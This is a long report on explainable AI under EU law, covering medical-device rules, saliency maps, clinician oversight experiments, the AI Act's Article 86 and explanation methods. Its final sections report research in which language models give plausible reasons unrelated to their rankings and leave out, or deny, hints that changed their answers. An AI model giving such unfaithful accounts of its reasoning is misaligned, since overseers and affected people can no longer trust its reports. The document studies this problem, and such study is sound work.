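Most AI-enabled medical devices require a notified body and are therefore high-risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Their makers must satisfy both the MDR and the AI Act once the AI Act's duties start to apply. The MDR concentrates on evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended. It requires manufacturers to reduce user errors and consider users' training, but it does not require explanations of individual outputs. The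 AI Act adds the duties on interpretation and oversight. Official guidance recommends a single set of technical documentation for both laws, as Hogan Lovells explains.

Medical devices may not remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe said it was disappointed that the 2026 amendments to the Act had kept them there. In December 2025 the European Commission had proposed a reform of the device rules that would move these devices to another part of the Act. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying the device rules.

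Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to the same move when members of the Parliament proposed it in the spring, arguing that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that Germany's TÜV association warned against the change in September. Some of the association's members are notified bodies, however, and so have a commercial interest in the rules. The move would mainly affect systems such as X-ray readers. Articles 13, 14 and 26 would still cover the decision aid if Hummel and colleagues are right that it belongs in Annex III.

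### Saliency maps, and a test that some of them failed

Many medical AI systems read images, and developers usually explain them with a *saliency map*. This is a feature attribution for a picture. It gives each pixel or small area a number for its influence on the output and displays the numbers as colours over the image. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel i,

|∂S / ∂xᵢ|

Here S is the model's score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A large value means a slight change in that pixel would change the score a lot.

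Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works with larger areas. A late layer of an image network holds a set of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it raises the score for the diagnosis, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. The result is a smooth patch of colour when stretched over an X-ray.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They devised two tests:

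1. Take a trained network and replace its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. The network loses what it learned, so the map should change.
2. Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network to memorise them. Its map should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce much sharper pictures, failed. Their maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any trained model. A doctor might find such a map convincing because it traced the ribs and heart clearly, although it would have looked much the same for a network that could no longer recognise anything.

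Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the model. Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at marking the location of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists, especially on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. When a map marks the wrong place, a doctor can't tell whether the network relied on that part of the image or the map is inaccurate.

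### What doctors did when they saw explanations

The closest evidence to the decision aid comes from a study in which Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe drugs for patients with sepsis, using cases shown on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no suggestion, what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI, or an AI-suggested dose with a simple explanation of which features mattered most. The AI's suggestions influenced the doses the doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful an explanation was did not match its effect on what they prescribed.

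That last result is a warning for anyone who designs explanations by asking clinicians what they want, as the decision aid's developers did. Interviews can show which predictions clinicians need and whether a display confuses them, but not whether the display improves their decisions.

Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) had 116 dermatologists diagnose images of moles and melanomas, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an AI that also named the suspicious features and marked them on the image. Average accuracy, weighting melanomas and harmless moles equally, rose from 66.2 per cent to 72.3 per cent with the AI. The explanations brought it to 73.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Meanwhile, the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses rose by about 12 per cent and their trust in the system by about 18 per cent. All the doctors went through the three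 phases in the same order, so practice may account for part of any change.

A 2025 follow-up by the same group, with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, found that explanations gave a small benefit, raising accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the AI alone. These explanations used the vocabulary of dermatology, which may make them more useful than a patch of colour. Still, confidence and trust rose much more than accuracy, which is worrying in an overseer, who has to stay alert to errors.

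Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how clinicians oversee deliberately biased models. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from an ordinary model, and others from models with a built-in bias, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in every patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without a heatmap. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the bias.

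Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. It changed as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians would have done better without any AI. Two thirds of them had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, which suggests that training might help. But these were written cases in an online survey, and clinicians may look more carefully with a real patient.

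### More accurate overall, and worse at catching errors

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments on how people respond to explanations. It sorted the findings by type and did not calculate an average effect. Explanations often made people more willing to accept an AI's advice, but the results for trust and performance conflicted. Most of the experiments took place online, and many used mock-ups instead of a working AI. Among the studies that examined whether people notice errors, the review found a pattern of explanations improving overall performance but making people worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

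These two results are compatible. Suppose a model is correct for 80 of 100 patients. Doctors who reject its advice are right only when the advice is wrong.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| With explanations | 76 | 5 | 81 |

The doctors make five more correct decisions because the explanations persuade them to follow a model that is usually right. They also catch three fewer of its errors. A hospital that looked only at the total would conclude that the explanations had improved oversight. With the decision aid, the additional missed errors could include the short stay predicted for the very ill patient.

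Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) found something similar with 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with an AI's advice. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 93 per cent of the time if they saw the relevant area marked on the image, and 85 per cent of the time if they instead saw an explanation of how the AI generally reaches its conclusions. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 24 and 26 per cent respectively. The marked area made physicians quicker to trust the AI whether or not its advice was right.

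Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. People who saw a model with only two inputs and visible weights predicted its output better than people who saw an opaque one. But they were worse at correcting it when it made a large error, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An overseer who understands a model's calculation can still miss an unusual case in which the calculation should not apply.

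Some explanations seem to make people more critical. Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew (2023) compared counterfactuals with a list of important features in a task where people assessed stroke patients' exercises. People who saw counterfactuals accepted wrong advice about 21 per cent less often. The study had only seven therapists and ten laypeople, so the finding needs a larger replication. Counterfactuals may work better here because they make people consider another outcome, whereas a list of features gives reasons for the model's output.

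Saliency maps have a mixed record too. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that they can help people but quite often make no difference or even worsen performance. They helped less often in tasks about the image itself than in tasks about the AI, which suggests they are better suited to developers examining a model than to doctors examining a patient.

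### Overseers who can see the problem and follow the advice anyway

Better explanations would not remove every obstacle to oversight. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers found that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

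The experiment compared different AIs and did not test whether explanations change what overseers do, but it suggests that an overseer needs a reason to object as well as the ability to see a fault. The intensive-care coordinator wants to protect the patient who may have to move, but she also needs the bed for someone else, and a short predicted stay gives her a respectable reason to free it.

### Validation or explanation?

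Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that hospitals should not rely on explanations to judge whether a particular prediction is right. If a heatmap for pneumonia highlights part of a lung, the doctor still does not know what the model detected there. It might be fluid or a feature of the image unrelated to disease. Doctors tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can help developers find faults, but they want hospitals to base their trust on thorough validation. This means measuring a model's errors on many patients, including patients at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

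John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. Heatmaps then helped the researchers trace the cause. The networks had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

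The usual reply is that validation gives averages, while the coordinator has to decide about one patient. As with the refused loan, a good average is weak evidence about a particular person, and figures for smaller groups only partly solve the problem. But an explanation does not necessarily solve it either. In Jabbour's experiment, the heatmaps contained evidence against individual predictions, but most of the harm remained.

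An explanation is most likely to help where the coordinator can check it against something she knows. She can recognise a reading from a slipped oxygen sensor, or notice that the aid has no information about tomorrow's operation. A plain list of the readings and facts behind the prediction might serve her as well as a heatmap, which shows only the five features with the most influence. The aid could also warn her when a patient differs greatly from those in the training data, or show how uncertain the prediction is. Some of the experiments in the 2026 review found that confidence scores help people adjust their trust, though the scores give no insight into the model's reasoning.

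The heatmap also needs validation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take little effort but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments, which take more and have to fit the setting. For the decision aid, the company could show coordinators past cases with known outcomes and include some false predictions, as Jabbour and colleagues did. Only half of the coordinators would see the heatmap. If they did not catch more of the dangerous errors than the other half, the company would have no good grounds for listing the heatmap as an oversight measure under Article 14.

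## The AI Act's right to explanation and the research agenda it set

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act help the hospital and its staff, but the patient who has to give up her bed must rely on Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions from the organisation that made them. Opacity was one reason for the Act. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a result, so it is hard to tell whether someone lost a job or a benefit unfairly.

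### Who can ask, and whom

Suppose an employer's software rates job applicants from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads every CV with the rating beside it and rejects a woman who has a rating of 58. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, she has a right to an explanation if four conditions hold:

- The software is a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, such as tools for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are on the list, but Article 86 leaves them out.
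- The employer took the decision "on the basis of" the software's output.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree.
- She considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She makes her request to the employer, which is the deployer, and need not deal with the company that made the software. The last condition depends on her own view, so she does not have to prove harm first. National or EU law can make exceptions, for instance for the police.

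The second condition is looser than the GDPR's, which covers decisions "based solely" on automated processing. But recital 171 of the AI Act describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, so the employer could argue that the recruiter relied mainly on the CV. The applicant has the better argument because a recital cannot override an article. A court could still use the recital to exclude cases in which the rating hardly mattered.

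A system on the Annex III list can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that companies could use these exemptions to avoid explaining systems that ought to count as high-risk. The Act limits this danger by treating any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. Software that rates applicants profiles them, so the employer could not use this exemption.

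### What are "the main elements of the decision"?

The applicant can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision is the rejection, not the rating. A list of SHAP values would explain why the software gave her 58 points, but she still would not know whether the recruiter relied on the rating or rejected her for lack of a driving licence.

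According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An employer that answered only that the main elements were "qualifications, experience and an automated assessment" would give the applicant nothing she could use, because the same would be true of every applicant. She needs to know that the software marked her down for a two-year gap in her employment, and that the recruiter saw the low rating and did not look into the gap. If she spent those two years caring for a child, she may have grounds for a discrimination complaint.

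The word "main" lets the employer leave out minor factors, but the article does not specify how to identify the major ones, so the conflict between measures of faithfulness matters here too. If nobody wrote down the recruiter's reasons, the employer can only ask her months later what she was thinking. An employer that takes the duty seriously has to record, at the time, what the software showed and how the recruiter interpreted it.

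Metikoš and Ausloos argue that the AI Act raises problems similar to those courts have faced with the GDPR right, including how to balance it against other interests. For instance, Article 86 does not mention trade secrets, and the software company may have told the employer very little.

### When other EU law takes over

Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. How much is left for it depends on the kind of decision:

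| Decision | Main source of an explanation | What Article 86 could add |
|---|---|---|
| A phone company refuses CK on the strength of a score | GDPR | Little |
| A loan officer weighs a score with other evidence and refuses consumer credit | Consumer Credit Directive | Little |
| A recruiter reads a CV and a rating and rejects the applicant | Article 86 | The whole explanation, unless the rating was decisive |
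| A welfare office investigates an applicant flagged by its model | Article 86, if an investigation affects her enough | The whole explanation |
| A doctor uses an X-ray reader that is high-risk only as a medical device | None of these laws | Nothing, because the system is not in Annex III |

The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 can fill gaps in another right as well as apply where no other right exists. In the SCHUFA case, the GDPR right was against the agency, which could not tell an applicant what the lender had done with the score. The applicant could argue that Article 86 still entitles her to that explanation from the lender, although the Consumer Credit Directive now covers most of it.

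In April 2024, AlgoSoc doubted that the AI Act's right to explanation would add much. The Commission had left it out of its original proposal because it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harm. The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" in the SCHUFA case then brought some partly automated decisions under the GDPR. AlgoSoc thought it might even be easier to ask a national court for a system's technical documentation and logs. Since then, the ruling in CK's case has strengthened the GDPR right, and the Consumer Credit Directive has come to cover most loans.

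AlgoSoc's scepticism has therefore proved justified for credit. It is less convincing for hiring and public benefits, where a person usually takes the final decision and where AlgoSoc expects the right to be useful. The right also covers systems that use no personal data. For example, if software that plans shifts from anonymised location data cut a driver's hours, he could ask why without going to court.

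Consumer groups want much more from the article. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) speaks for more than 40 national organisations, and asks for official guidelines under which:

- deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request;
- a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why, within a short deadline;
- the explanation would help people spot breaches of the AI Act, so that they could complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

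The first demand goes beyond the Act's wording, since a right "to obtain" an explanation normally presupposes a request, but it would help people who do not know the right exists. The third makes sense for some breaches, because an explanation of the system's role could reveal that nobody with any authority had checked its output. But BEUC also hopes that explanations will expose biased data and poor validation, which an explanation of one rejection can rarely do. In Amsterdam, the evidence of bias came from counting wrong flags across whole groups. An applicant could at most learn enough to ask an authority to run such a test.

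### Does the right apply yet?

An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These had been due to apply from August 2026 to systems in Annex III and from August 2027 to systems built into regulated products. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

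The amendment did not change the wording of Article 86. The article is in the chapter on monitoring and remedies, whereas the postponed duties are in the chapter on high-risk systems. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The rejected applicant could therefore argue that the right already applies to any type of system listed in Annex III.

The employer would reply that a system cannot be "high-risk" in law before the rules that classify it take effect, and those rules are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. If the delay covers them too, Article 86 would not apply to any system until December 2027. A court would have to decide whether the article's placement outside that chapter, which favours the applicant, outweighs its dependence on the classification. Even if she won, the employer would have to explain software whose maker was not yet required to give it instructions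 under Article 13. Anyone who can rely on the GDPR would be wiser to do so for now.

### Standards that do not reach Article 86

The delay also gives the standards bodies time. The AI Act describes transparency in general terms and leaves the detail to *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Günther and colleagues report that two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were still developing them in October 2026. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, companies that follow it have a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers.

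For high-risk systems, the presumption covers requirements such as those in Article 13, but not a deployer's duty under Article 86. With a finished standard, a software company could know what to put in its instructions, but the employer would still have no official guidance on what to tell the applicant. This gap is a good reason to issue the guidelines BEUC wants.

### Turning legal text into technical requirements

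Without waiting for official answers, several teams of computer scientists and lawyers have tried to work out from the laws what an explanation method would have to be able to do.

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked for the European Commission, concluded in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the draft Act neither banned opaque models nor required XAI. Some people had thought it would force companies to replace opaque models, and others that explanation techniques would be enough to comply. The Commission's draft relied instead on documentation and human oversight. Article 86, which was added later, does not name a technique either.

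*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) found that other EU laws also do not ask for "global" or "local" explanations in those terms, so it worked back from the purposes of the laws. Besides letting people contest decisions, these include reducing companies' information advantage, controlling a system's performance, checking individual results, and keeping public administration open.

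Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, examined laws beyond the AI Act that already applied. One of their cases comes from company law. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a director who lacks expertise may rely on an adviser only if the adviser is independent and qualified, the director supplies all the relevant information, and the director then checks whether the advice is plausible. If a director buys a company on a model's recommendation and the purchase fails, he has to show that he made this check to avoid paying damages. He can hardly do that if all he saw was the word "buy".

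They compared what such a director needs with what the GDPR and the rules on product safety and liability require. Their list of 17 properties combined 12 from earlier research with five of their own, such as whether someone can store the explanation for a later lawsuit. The needs differed:

| | Director checking advice | Person contesting a decision | Developer looking for defects |
|---|---|---|---|
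| Reader | Lay people and specialists | Lay people | Machine-learning experts |
| Must the same input always give the same explanation? | Yes | Yes | No, because experts can run the method repeatedly |
| Must it be short? | Yes, weighed against completeness | Yes, weighed against completeness | No |
| Recommended type | Feature attribution or similar | Counterfactuals and feature attribution together | A readable model or global explanations |

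All three need a faithful explanation, and Fresz and colleagues found that current methods mostly cannot guarantee one. They suggest using several methods and seeing whether the results agree, though they admit that agreement is not conclusive. This approach is also hard to use because methods often conflict, and a director could end up with two explanations and not know which to check.

### Scoring methods against Article 86

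Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, went a step further and gave each method a number for each part of the Act. They collected 30 surveys that together covered over 100 methods, and concentrated on those that at least ten of the surveys cited. The scoring then had four steps:

1. The legal expert on the team read each provision and marked which properties it requires. For Article 86, an explanation should name only features that influenced the output and miss none that did. It should be stable and short, and at least partly resistant to manipulation.
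2. The team rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers then checked them against the literature and changed all of them.
3. They excluded methods of the wrong kind. Article 86 concerns one decision that someone has already taken, so a method that only describes average behaviour drops out.
4. They combined the ratings.

Within each group of properties, a method's score is

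w = Σ λₛ · rₛ / Σ λₛ

Here rₛ is the rating for property s divided by 5, and λₛ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the unweighted average of the group scores. Anchors, a method that finds a short if-then rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output, has a rating of 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness score is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33.

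Applied to the published ratings, the formula gives these results for Article 86:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules weighted with SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

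The researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But SHAP's lead depends far more on its ratings than on those weights. SHAP got 5 out of 5 for missing no feature that matters. Yet in the earlier loan example, it could give high credit use a value of zero, depending on the comparison group, even though the applicant would have got the loan with lower credit use. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its overall score would be 0.67 and Anchors would rank first.

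Sovrano and colleagues say the scores are meant to help engineers choose a method, not to prove compliance. They are useful for that, mainly because anyone who disagrees with a rating can change it and recalculate. The ranking leaves out readable models such as SCHUFA's table, which might serve an applicant better than any method it includes. The scores for methods such as SHAP also cover only explanations of a model's output, while the rejected applicant is entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the recruiter's decision as well.

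### Explanation cards: what a loan applicant may conclude

Günther and colleagues, who had earlier shown that many explanations reveal almost nothing about a complex model, proposed a remedy in October 2026, the *explanation card*. The card accompanies an ordinary explanation and states in plain language what the reader may and may not conclude from it. The organisation that gives the explanation, rather than the reader, has to work this out.

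In their loan example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. It tells her she would have got the loan with $14,000. She expects a raise of $5,000 a year and plans to save all of it and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that saving more than $14,000 would not hurt her application, and that being two years older and better paid will not matter. She may also suppose that the bank would give people like her the same advice. A counterfactual guarantees none of this, because it describes only one altered version of her record.

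To write a card, the bank looks for a range around the counterfactual within which the model always approves. This range has a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every feature, such that the model's score f(x) is at least the bank's threshold t for every record x between them. A limit can be infinite, for instance if any larger amount of savings is also fine. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a range is informative in their strict sense. A counterfactual is uninformative if it has no such range and the same change does not reliably work for similar applicants.

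They made a sample card for a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The card advises a young applicant without savings to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this will work only if she does not open a current account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job or more dependants could change the result. The condition about the current account is odd enough that she might want to challenge it, and an ordinary counterfactual would not have revealed it.

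A card could also have helped the applicant who took a better-paid job in another city and lost her points for time at her address. It would have shown her that €12,000 more income is enough only if she has lived at her address for at least a year. The bank can find this condition without a causal model of her life, because it only has to know which changes would make the extra income insufficient, not which changes will happen. The card would not protect her if the bank retrained its model.

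Decision trees make such cards easy to write because they already sort applicants into ranges. For a large neural network, the bank would have to prove that the model approves every record in the range, which can be very hard to compute. Where a small tree predicts well enough, the bank could just show the applicant the branch that led to her refusal.

### Explanation cards: what a doctor may conclude

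In the second example, a doctor uses a model to estimate whether a 43-year-old patient has chronic heart disease. The SHAP value for the patient's age is −0.22, so age lowers the estimate. A chart of many patients shows values between about −0.3 and −0.1 at this age and around zero at 53. It seems to follow that the same patient would get a higher estimate if he were ten years older.

That may be wrong, because the SHAP values of his other features can change with his age too. Suppose that at 53 the value for age were 0.2 higher but the value for chest pain during exercise were 0.3 lower. The estimate would then fall by 0.1, even though the chart for age slopes upwards. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the chart rises but the model's estimate falls.

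Their card tests the conclusion by taking the 50 patients most similar to this one, varying each patient's age while keeping everything else fixed, and recording how the model's estimate changes. Two dotted lines on the chart mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor should read the chart in the obvious way only if the lines are close together.

The chart is exact for an additive model, in which each feature has its own curve, such as the kind Amsterdam used for Smart Check. Günther and colleagues prove that a complex model can be close to additive among similar patients. If the part of each SHAP value that its own feature does not account for has a variance of at most ε, an additive model matches the complex one with an average squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error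 of up to 0.1. That is large for a risk between 0 and 1, so the guarantee helps only when each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature.

Günther and colleagues leave testing whether cards reduce misunderstandings to future work. The experiments with doctors are a reason for caution, since several displays that looked helpful did not improve decisions. But unlike an ordinary heatmap, the heart card can include an instruction to disregard the explanation, which matters for oversight. Günther and colleagues suggest that software companies supply cards under Article 13, and that deployers use them as material for the explanations they must give under Article 86. The employer that rejected the job applicant would still have to add what the recruiter did.

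### Did the law set this agenda?

All these studies took their questions from European law, but that does not mean the law steered the field as a whole. Most papers on explanation methods could mention the GDPR in the introduction without changing anything else.

The dates of the methods are better evidence. Three of those that Sovrano and colleagues scored date from 2001, 2008 and 2015, before the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. The LIME paper, published two months before the adoption, justified its method by the need to trust models and find their faults. DARPA announced its programme later in 2016 for American military reasons. The tools' main users, engineers looking for errors, would have wanted them without any law. Feature attribution would probably have developed much as it did if the GDPR had never existed.

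Counterfactual explanations, a method designed around the GDPR, are the clearest example of law shaping research. DiCE and the research on recourse grew out of that method, and research later influenced the law in CK's case.

Funding offers mixed evidence that the law shaped this research. From 2019 the European Research Council funded a large project called XAI, led by the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti. Researchers choose the topics of these grants themselves, so the grant shows that European money was available for the subject, not that lawmakers directed it there. The explanation cards are stronger evidence, because part of their funding came from the Carl Zeiss Foundation through a centre for AI and law, where legal questions are central to the work.

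The law has had a more visible effect on how researchers judge explanations. *XAI Desiderata* condensed the 17 properties used by Fresz and colleagues into six criteria linked to the AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence Explainability Requirements of the AI Act*, by Walke, Bennek and Winkler, likewise drew requirements from the legal texts and gathered metrics for measuring compliance. The test in these papers is whether an explanation would let someone unfamiliar with the system dispute a decision, which is harder to meet than the test a researcher could use twenty years ago, whether the explanation helped an engineer.

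### Citing the law and meeting its terms

Górski argues that people often use the language of explainability as their only justification for saying that a system complies with the law. He cites research on tax law in which lawyers found that technical explanations looked nothing like the material they normally work with. His criticism applies to any paper that starts with a right to explanation and ends with a ranking of features, but doesn't address who will read the ranking or what that person can do next.

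It fits the studies described here less well. Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods do not meet the law's requirements, and Günther and colleagues built their cards because ordinary explanations mislead people. But these studies still mostly explain models, whereas the legal experts in the study by State and colleagues wanted the bank to justify its decision. An applicant could receive a perfect card and still not know why the bank thinks its rule is fair.

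Researchers can reply that the law's terms are still unfinished. Fresz and colleagues want standards to recommend properties or methods for particular uses, and they want lawmakers to learn what the methods cannot do. This advice could make a difference while CEN and CENELEC are still drafting the standards. But companies will also push for what they want. They can more easily pay staff to sit on committees for years, and they would rather not have to publish unfavourable test results.

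The usefulness of a standard depends heavily on what researchers ask for. If it simply named SHAP because that method came first in a ranking, a company could gain the presumption of conformity by supplying a list of numbers that its customers misread. If the standard instead required the company to state when an explanation holds and report how often it fails, an authority could check those claims.

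## Language models that state their own reasons

SHAP values, counterfactuals and explanation cards come from a separate program that examines a finished model, whereas a large language model can write its own explanation. An employer might give one a job advert and sixty CVs, and ask it to rank the applicants and write a reason for each rejection. The AI Act lists this use as high-risk. One rejected applicant might read, "The role requires experience of leading a team, which your CV does not show." This reason is specific and easy to follow, unlike the tables and rules that the legal experts criticised in the study by State and colleagues, but it may have nothing to do with why the model ranked her 41st.

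### A plausible reason for any decision

A language model writes text in short pieces and calculates each piece from all the text before it, including what it has already written. If it ranks a job applicant before giving a reason, the rank is part of the text it continues, and it produces a reason that fits that rank. Nothing in the process ensures that the reason describes the calculation behind the rank. If the reason comes first, it can affect the rank, but the model still processes the applicant's whole CV, so the rank may also depend on parts that the reason leaves out.

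In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five language models to explain decisions they had not made. Each model also had to explain the opposite decision about the same person. Apart from four technical failures, the models supplied both explanations every time.

A tenant can be sure that her hobbies did not affect her SCHUFA score, because the points table has no row for them. A language model that ranks job applicants takes the whole CV as input, including the applicant's name, university and hobbies, and how formally she writes. Any of these can affect her rank, and no list shows which ones did. Free text also makes SHAP and counterfactual searches harder to apply, because someone must first decide how to divide the CV into features.

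### Unequal explanations of the same decision

Veldanda's main question was whether models explain identical decisions equally well for different groups. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each had two versions with the same facts and the same decision, but with a name or description that signalled a different gender, race, age or religion. The models were Qwen3 32B, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and two from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Together they produced 400 pairs of explanations. Software measured the gap within each pair:

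| Measure | Average gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 2.0 school grades | 0.86 |
| Hedging (words such as "may") | 0.0096 on a weighted scale | 0.81 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 0.77 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.68 |
| Length | 30 words | 0.46 |

The effect size is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, and Veldanda counts 0.8 or more as large.

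These figures are weaker evidence of unfairness than they appear, because they measure the size of each difference but not its direction. If a model wrote 20 more words about the woman in one pair and 20 fewer in the next, the average gap would be 20, even though neither sex had received more words overall. Swapping one woman's name for another's would probably change the wording too, but the study includes no such pairs for comparison.

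When Veldanda looked at the direction of the differences, only four of 25 were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one. Women got explanations that were about 17 words longer than men's and gave more distinct reasons. Muslims got about 1.5 fewer reasons than Christians, but that result comes from only eight scenarios.

The choice of model made a clearer difference. The average gap in length was 74 words for Qwen3 and under 13 for LLaMA. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation. The experiment's limit on output length may have contributed, if Qwen3 used part of it on preliminary reasoning that Veldanda then removed. Whatever the cause, a very short explanation gives an applicant less to contest.

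Veldanda also tried telling the two models with the largest gaps to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail. Neither instruction significantly narrowed the gaps in length, tone or reading difficulty. An employer therefore can't assume that a sentence in the prompt will make the explanations equal.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Miles Turpin and colleagues started the current research on this question in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put misleading cues into prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so the right answer was always in the same position. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention the cues.

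Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they give a final answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
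4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model's text denied that the question contained a hint.

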